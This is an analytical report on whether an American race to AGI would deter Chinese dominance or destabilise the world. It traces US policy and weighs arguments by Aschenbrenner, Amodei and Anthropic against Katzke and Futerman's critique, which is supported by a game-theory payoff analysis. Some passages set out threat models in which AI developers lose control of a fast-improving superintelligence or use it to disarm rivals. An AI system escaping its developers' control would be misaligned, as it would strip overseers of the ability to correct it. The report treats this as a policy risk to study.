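# Would an American race to AGI prevent Chinese dominance in AI or make the world less stable?

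## What the question asks and how it became American policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many American officials, technology executives and analysts argue that the United States needs a clear strategy to reach it before China does. They say that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would otherwise dominate AI and could use it to dominate other countries, and that an American lead would deter this. Critics reply that a declared race could provoke the Chinese effort that Washington fears, raise the risk of war and push safety work aside. Both sides use words such as "AGI", "race" and "deter" as though everyone agreed on their meaning, but people define them differently, which causes much of the disagreement.

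### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system that could draft a contract, repair a power grid's software and design a laboratory experiment, all to a good professional standard, would come close. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, set a higher standard in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It defines AGI as matching or beating humans in "all cognitive domains" and surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent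 researcher Kristy Loke describe a common understanding of AGI that includes a strategic claim, that the first country to build it gains a crucial advantage. Defining AGI this way assumes part of the answer to this report's question.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, an ASI might do ten years of weapons research in a month, by methods its operators could not follow. The Trump administration uses the term much more loosely. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the president had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So when Trump called the US the "world leader in superintelligence" that November, in a speech quoted in The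 Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he was talking about AI in general.

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears that the other will reach AGI or ASI first. Washington would be racing if it cut a six-month safety test to six weeks because it expected a Chinese release. Two countries that build data centres for their own hospitals are not racing, even if they build at the same time. Specialists disagree about how to describe the contest. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor choose a definition and cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate AI races between the United States and China.

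Three more terms come from the study of war. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. AI that could find every Chinese missile submarine and mobile launcher would give its holder such an advantage by removing China's ability to retaliate. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power gains by striking first, as when two states both have submarines that would survive an attack and retaliate. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. For example, Washington builds a missile shield to protect its cities, and Beijing builds more missiles because it sees the shield as cover for a first strike.

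### Four things that "deter" can mean

People who say that an American lead would deter China may have any of four effects in mind.

| Meaning | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dissuasion | Beijing gives up the contest, or never enters it, because it expects to lose | Chinese leaders believe that the lead is real and lasting, and can live with second place |
| Denial | China keeps trying but cannot get the means | The United States and its allies control something that China cannot make, buy, rent or steal |
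| Punishment | Beijing refrains from aggression because a stronger America could make it pay | The lead turns into military or economic strength, and the threat is believable |
| Bargaining | Washington uses the lead to win better terms in negotiation | Washington wants a deal, and Beijing expects it to keep one |

These effects need not occur together, and one can work against another. Withholding chips is a form of denial, but it also shows Beijing that Washington means to keep China behind, which may lead it to try harder rather than give up. An American lead may also discourage China from attacking Taiwan without dissuading it from building AGI. Evidence that a race would achieve one of these effects is therefore poor evidence that it would achieve the others.

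In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller similarly sorts strategies into denial, punishment and positive inducements, but he applies them to a new problem for the country leading in AGI development, which is how to deter a rival from attacking its laboratories and data centres. He adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Those beliefs matter for all four meanings, because an American lead will not dissuade Beijing if Beijing doubts that it exists, and may frighten Beijing into acting early if Beijing overestimates it.

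### How the idea entered policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a detailed history, based largely on a research paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It is therefore not independent of the essay in The Wire China, and both criticize the race story. American fears of losing began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

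Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, three ideas took hold among Biden's officials and the experts around them: "short timelines", meaning that AGI was imminent; "fast takeoff", meaning that it would arrive suddenly; and decisive strategic advantage. The argument for racing depends on all three. If AGI is near, a few months matter. If takeoff is fast, a lead of a few months becomes very large before the follower can copy it. And if that lead gives a decisive strategic advantage, coming second is worth almost nothing. Without a fast takeoff, the follower has time to catch up, so an all-out sprint achieves much less.

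It is harder to establish how much these ideas influenced the administration. Transformer cites interviews in which senior Biden staff anonymously told Axios in January 2025 that every move aimed to keep China from winning at AI. This is good evidence that competition with China motivated the administration, but weaker evidence that AGI did. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are similarly cautious in The Wire China, writing that the wish for an AGI lead "reportedly" helped to motivate the chip controls.

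The plainest official call for a race came from outside the executive branch, in the November 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch the power and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

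The recommendation sets a goal and proposes some procurement tools. It does not explain what the United States should do with AGI or how China would respond to the programme. The introduction to the report's summary mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that Beijing wants to dominate, alongside batteries and aviation, and does not say that China has an AGI project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) the following February that America had to be "the first mover", and that the commissioners had "sort of left" the method to the executive branch.

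By then Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2025 the White House published his own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with *Winning the Race* on the cover. In its opening quotation, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called victory "non-negotiable" in the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's introduction compares the AI race to the space race. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers.

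But the goal of the race had changed. The government's *AI Action Plan* page defines the winner as whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", because that country will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. The three pillars in the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Under the third, officials propose exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls against adversaries. The summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. By this definition, a country could win by selling more software and hardware than China, without ever building AGI.

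In September 2026 Trump spoke of the contest in starker terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A day later, in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's report, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), also quotes his reason for not cooperating: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot".

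That last remark matters for the bargaining meaning of "deter", because people who want a lead to negotiate with expect Washington to use it to get a deal, and the president treated it as a reason not to make one. He was not wholly consistent, since the summit had produced some progress on AI, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" to manage, then said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

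### The part that industry played

Transformer's central charge is that AI companies spread the race story because it served them. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that used the same warning against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. The military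 contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and in the same years won contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale.

AI companies say the danger of Chinese dominance is real. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, holds that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. OpenAI describes a choice between democratic AI and the Chinese Communist Party's autocratic AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. It would then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior, AI-enhanced military.

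But the companies do not want the same policies. Anthropic asks for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies appeal to beating China, which supports Transformer's view that the story can justify almost anything. Their disagreement also makes it hard to blame "the industry" for any particular policy. The officials Transformer connects with the 2022 chip controls came mostly from research institutes. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Much of the money behind that network came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is its own primary funder.

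There is strong evidence of lobbying but weaker evidence that it created the policy. Atlantic Council experts noted that the Action Plan drew on more than ten thousand public comments, "especially" from American industry, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects the companies' praise for the plan. There were also personal links. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners who approved the 2024 call for an AGI programme, is an adviser to Karp and became an under secretary of state under Trump. None of this shows whether the story is true, and Transformer itself acknowledges that some who tell it are sincere. Lobbying alone also doesn't easily explain the events of September 2026, when Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down and Trump kept racing without them.

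### One strategy or several

The Biden administration pursued something like a strategy of denial, restricting chips so that China could not reach AGI first. Trump's team still spoke of a "race" but dropped much of that reasoning. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI on American chips to a China that builds its own. If the race is not to AGI, the case for restricting chips is much weaker. The rules have shifted accordingly. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026), relaying CNBC, reports that as late as November 2026 the Commerce Department was still closing a gap that let Chinese firms use Nvidia chips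 remotely through third countries, after criticism from the Treasury secretary and members of Congress.

Domestic oversight has been no steadier. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a turn in the other direction. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard pointed out that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

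On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to coordinate the government so that America keeps leading, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The Justice Department has added its own task force, whose founding memorandum treats American leadership as something to safeguard "against compromise", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). By early December the companies had promised the White House that they would have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee would meet by 31 January, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*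 (2026).

Congress, meanwhile, was worried about whose models businesses use, a contest that a country can lose even if it leads in the most capable models. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners warned that American businesses already depend on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations in the USCC report of the same week, with AI, chips and data security prominent among them. The Commission lists the "AI tech stack" among the topics of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

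The United States has consistently aimed to stay ahead of China, but has held several incompatible ideas of what being ahead means. A clear strategy to reach AGI first remains a proposal that no administration has carried out, so nobody can judge it simply by looking at what happened after 2022. The chip controls offer a partial test of denial, but there is less evidence about punishment, because a lead in commercial models does not by itself threaten anyone. RAND researchers made this point in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2026, calling dominance at the frontier "essential but insufficient". They argued that breakthroughs spread quickly to rivals, and that Washington still has to build the institutions that would turn a short lead into military strength before it disappears.

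## The case for an American lead

The fullest arguments for an American lead come from people who expect AI to settle the balance of power between states within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes his in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes his in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His company published its own version in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The argument they share has five premises and a conclusion:

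1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever controls it will gain great military and economic power.
3. China will try to build it.
4. In the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, it would entrench authoritarian rule.
5. The United States and its allies can gain a lead and keep it.
6. Therefore the United States should get there first.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Supporters can reply that the premises are not independent, since China is more likely to want a technology that brings great power, and that a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship would justify a great deal of effort.

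### The reasons for each premise, and what would make it false

The belief that AGI is near comes from scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Aschenbrenner counts this growth in tenfold steps, as Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), and suggested that AGI would arrive around 2027. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, could arrive as early as 2026. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) he thought 2026 or 2027 most likely, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he expected it if the scaling laws held for another year or two. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in the ChinAI newsletter, asks why the date has moved to 2028. The change is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic expects such systems by 2028, which could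 still mean 2027. Still, a forecast that keeps moving is a weaker reason for haste. The belief that AGI is near would be wrong if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if models kept improving on tests but could not do most of the work that people do.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military case for a lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least as large as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would put a country's weapons at least 20 to 30 years ahead. He thinks this would be a decisive strategic advantage, because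 the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces and shoot down any remaining missiles. Amodei compares such a gap to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The evidence so far is much narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government would have had such a tool first if a Chinese lab had built it. The tool gives its owner a serious advantage in hacking, but that is far less than the ability to disarm a nuclear power. Amodei also lists things that greater intelligence cannot speed up, such as building hardware, running experiments and changing how institutions work. If new weapons still took many years to test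 and manufacture, or if rivals copied them within months, a lead in AI would not make a country more powerful than its rivals. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expresses doubt that an American monopoly would last any longer than the one on the atomic bomb.

It is less clear that China will try to build AGI. Even Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to it. He compared dismissing China to dismissing Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and Google had not yet concentrated on competing with it. He expected rising AI revenues and enormous data centres to catch the attention of both Beijing and Washington. Anthropic says the party is already highly motivated, citing the tens of billions of dollars it has put into AI and semiconductors. But a government can spend that much on AI without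 aiming at AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that Chinese leaders would worry more about trailing American models by a year or two if they expected superintelligence. The premise that China will pursue AGI would be false if Beijing mainly wanted AI for its factories and public services, and stayed content with that as the models improved.

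One argument for an American lead is that AI could entrench authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and censors to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, defect or stage a coup. Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this check, with robotic police that always obey and lie detectors that expose disloyalty, so that a dictatorship might never fall. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and adds that China exports these technologies to other autocrats.

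This supports the claim about repression inside China better than the claim that China would dominate others. The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* finds Amodei's reasoning strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly complains that American policy has left "unspecified" what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions, but argues that its record makes the risk too great to run. The premise would be false if the party still depended on large numbers of people to enforce its rule. It would also be a much weaker reason for an American race if the party used AI to tighten its control at home without becoming more aggressive abroad.

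The three texts disagree most about what sustains a lead. Amodei and Anthropic think it is chips. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic also expects a lead in compute to widen by itself, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

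In 2024 Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would hold China back. He thought it could make good enough AI chips with an older manufacturing process, even if they cost two or three times as much for the same performance. He also noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought the American advantage lay in algorithms, and that it could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But a spy could pass on the essential ideas in an hour-long call. He may have underestimated how much chips would hold China back, since Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The premise would be false if China could make, smuggle or rent enough chips, or steal algorithms and finished models faster than American labs could improve on them.

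Even if true, the five premises don't support the conclusion if the two governments could agree to hold back, so Aschenbrenner argues that no such agreement would last. He says arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained a country little. In his view, a country that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain a decisive advantage within months, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. This reasoning assumes that a few months' lead would be decisive and that neither side could detect the other's cheating in time. If inspectors could spot a large training run early, an agreement would be much more stable than he suggests.

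### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to approach superintelligence with a "healthy lead" of about two years. He claims this would give them time to slow down for safety, which a two-month lead would not. He would start with security. American labs would protect their algorithms and model weights (the files that make up a finished AI model) from foreign spies, and companies would build their largest computing clusters in the United States rather than in dictatorships that offer easy money. The labs would also work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

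Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they have lost.

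Aschenbrenner's precedent for his deal is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build weapons. He calls it the only path "that's been shown to work". But it worked best on countries that did not yet have the bomb. It did not persuade the Soviet Union or China to give up theirs, and his deal has to win over China.

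The timing of the deal is also dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in the early stages, because each side will want to disable the other's data centres before the other gains a permanent lead. He presents the deal partly as a way to avoid a last-ditch attack. But if Washington offers it only when victory is certain, Beijing has to get through the most frightening period without any promise.

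### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei relies more on allies. His current guess at the best approach is an "entente", a name he takes from a RAND paper that was then forthcoming. The coalition would keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries and have "robust military superiority". It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported its strategy to promote democracy. He likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries were better off giving up competing and accepting the same offer.

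He is less confident than Aschenbrenner about what the lead would achieve. He does not claim in his essay that the coalition could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing typically avoid the term "decisive strategic advantage". His weaker claim is easier to believe, but it also implies a weaker military threat, because China would have less reason to give in if it could still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

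Amodei developed the argument about chips in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at a lower cost. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get them, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, but if it could not, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. He did not expect equality to be stable, because China could take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. He wrote that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should be able to benefit from AI in science and medicine.

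By June 2026 Amodei's terms for joining the coalition had become stricter. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do without changing how it governs. Amodei still hoped that the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the coalition would at least be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed repressive. In a January 2026 essay, he also wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

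### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In both, AI has transformed the economy and China still makes too few advanced chips. They differ in how much American technology Chinese labs can access.

In the scenario Anthropic wants for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has adopted AI faster than Washington, including in its military and hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across poorer countries, using older Chinese chips that they can spare because American chips serve the Chinese market.

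Three policies are supposed to decide which version comes true:

- Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly use the gap for remote access to train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.
- It acts against distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers.
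- It promotes American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

Anthropic's scenarios leave out the possibility that Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway. Anthropic considers the worry that controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking, but finds little evidence for it, since Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. It does not consider how else Beijing might respond to a policy designed to keep China one or two years behind.

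Anthropic ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. The company objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. It is therefore arguing for staying ahead over many years, and reaching AGI first would be only part of that.

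All three policies would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its models from copying, and exports enlarge its market. The Decoder reported that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement by a man who is helping to lead the commercial rush he warns about. But Anthropic turns away customers majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, according to Chhabra, and Amodei has asked for mandatory safety tests that could block the release of his own models.

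Such an interest is a good reason to check the company's figures against independent ones, but it doesn't refute the argument, because whether Huawei can make enough chips doesn't depend on who raises the subject. People outside the AI labs have reached the same conclusion. In the Washington Examiner article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye endorses a report by Bill Drexel for the Center for a New American Security. Laye describes Drexel as adamant that only a clear American lead will ensure a safe future.

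### What the lead is supposed to deter

The authors make different uses of the four meanings of "deter".

| | Dissuasion | Denial | Punishment | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Only at the end, when rivals know that they have lost | Keep algorithms and model weights from spies | American military power backs the rules | Noninterference and shared benefits in return for non-proliferation |
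| Amodei | Isolated rivals eventually give up competing | Withhold chips and chip-making equipment | The coalition's military superiority | Shared benefits in return for joining |
| Anthropic | Not claimed | Close gaps in chip controls and stop distillation | An "overwhelming" AI advantage discourages aggression | Better terms on AI governance, strategic competition and trade |

All three rely mainly on denial and bargaining. None of them expects China to stop trying just because America has declared a race or moved ahead. Aschenbrenner tells Americans to prepare for a "full-throated" Chinese effort. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, Chinese labs still reach each new capability, but a year or two late. Amodei comes closest to dissuasion, but in his scenario the coalition's rivals give up only after it has cut off their chips, surpassed them militarily and offered them something in return.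 A politician who says that a lead would make Beijing abandon AGI is therefore claiming more than the argument's main proponents do.

Advocates of an American lead write less than one might expect about deterrence through the threat of punishment. Anthropic asserts in a single sentence that an American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but does not say which acts it would deter or what Washington would threaten. An advantage in cyber defence, for example, might discourage hacking of American power grids without affecting Chinese plans for Taiwan.

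The bargaining part depends on whether Beijing would trust the offer. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but the lead he describes would let the United States destroy China's nuclear deterrent, and after that Beijing could do nothing if Washington broke its word. Amodei hopes that AI will help dissidents organise against repressive governments in ways those governments cannot block, so Chinese leaders could reasonably see the benefits his coalition offers as a threat to their own rule. Washington would also have to want a deal, and in September 2026 Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not cooperating. If Chinese leaders expect no acceptable terms from a victorious America, they have a strong reason to compete harder while they still can.

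## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises that make a race to superintelligence look necessary and argue that the same premises make it a mistake. The two work at the research group Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford. They call their argument an internal critique because it relies on what advocates of racing already believe. Advocates therefore can't answer it by saying that Katzke and Futerman underestimate the technology.

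The argument that racing is self-defeating rests on two premises that the case for racing also needs. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over every other military. The second is that governments are rational, know what ASI could do and care above all about their own survival. If ASI gave no such advantage, the United States could tolerate coming second, and if China knew nothing about ASI, it would not be competing to build it.

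Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage depends on a fast takeoff, because in a slow one, rivals who saw defeat coming would have time to interfere or catch up.

Three dangers follow. China would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. Engineers would have little time to check that their methods of control still worked on a system improving so fast. If the engineers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A country would have to avoid all three to win, and a race makes each one worse by rewarding speed and secrecy.

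The critique is stronger against some advocates than others. It applies fully to Aschenbrenner, who claims that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. It is weaker against Amodei, whose more modest aim would give Beijing less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to ASI, which is roughly what the White House proposed in its 2025 Action Plan. The critique applies much more clearly to the congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project.

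### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which Washington might build ASI without a serious risk of war.

One objection is that Beijing might not have grasped what artificial superintelligence (ASI) means. Opponents of a race reply that Washington would then have no reason to race, because there would be no Chinese effort to beat. But an advocate could want to finish before Beijing recognises what is at stake. That plan is consistent but poor, because Beijing would have to overlook the construction of enormous data centres and public calls in Washington for a race.

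Alternatively, Washington might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could, because electricity use, building work, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all reveal the project. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Stricter security would be expensive, deter good researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that are easier to attack. This reasoning has a weakness, because foreigners can detect a data centre much more easily than they can tell what its model can do. Beijing might therefore know about the project and still misjudge its progress. That would hardly make Americans safe, though, since Beijing could overestimate the progress and attack early.

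Espionage makes the problem worse. The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, but Beijing has more reason to use force if they can't.

The remaining possibility is that Beijing thinks it can win, and so sees no need to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman object that this requires a very close contest, in which both countries put nearly everything into speed. That is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants could convince Beijing that it was losing. A two-month lead might not, but it would be too short for his purposes.

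Katzke and Futerman's list leaves out a fourth possibility, that Beijing would see the danger clearly and still not dare to attack a nuclear power. They answer elsewhere in the paper that a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, might look less risky than permanent subjection. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they think a visible leap in capability could change that.

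### The trust dilemma

Advocates of racing can accept these dangers and still say that a race is inevitable. They usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman think ASI presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race.

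They illustrate the difference with invented payoffs:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This side races | 2 | 1 |

The table in their paper gives the payoffs as "2,0" when the row player cooperates and the column player defects. By convention the row player's payoff comes first, so a country that held back alone would get 2 and a lone racer would get 0. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma. The paper's text makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the table above follows the text.

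With these numbers, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. A country's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If that chance is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a country could think its rival was probably racing and still do better on average by holding back.

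But that result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a lone racer. If a lone racer gets 9, because racing against an idle rival is fairly safe and the prize is large, the threshold rises to 1/2. If it gets more than 10, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on the payoff of 0 for a lone abstainer, since a government that puts survival first might consider being at a rival's mercy much worse than a joint race. If the lone abstainer gets −7 instead, with the other original numbers unchanged, the threshold is again 1/2.

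Katzke and Futerman claim that the trust each side needs in order to choose restraint falls as the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and joint racing widens. This is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. Suppose joint restraint is worth 100, joint racing 1, lone racing 99 and lone restraint 0. The gap is 99, but each side still needs to be 50% confident that the other will show restraint. Katzke and Futerman therefore have to show both that a race would be terrible for everyone and that racing alone would be terrible for the country that did it.

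The three dangers support that claim to different degrees. A country that raced alone could still lose control of its AI or come to be ruled by the people who ran the AI. The danger of attack is less clear, because a rival that had agreed to hold back might not notice that the country was cheating until it was too late to respond.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race. The government believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad as losing control. To change this government's decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

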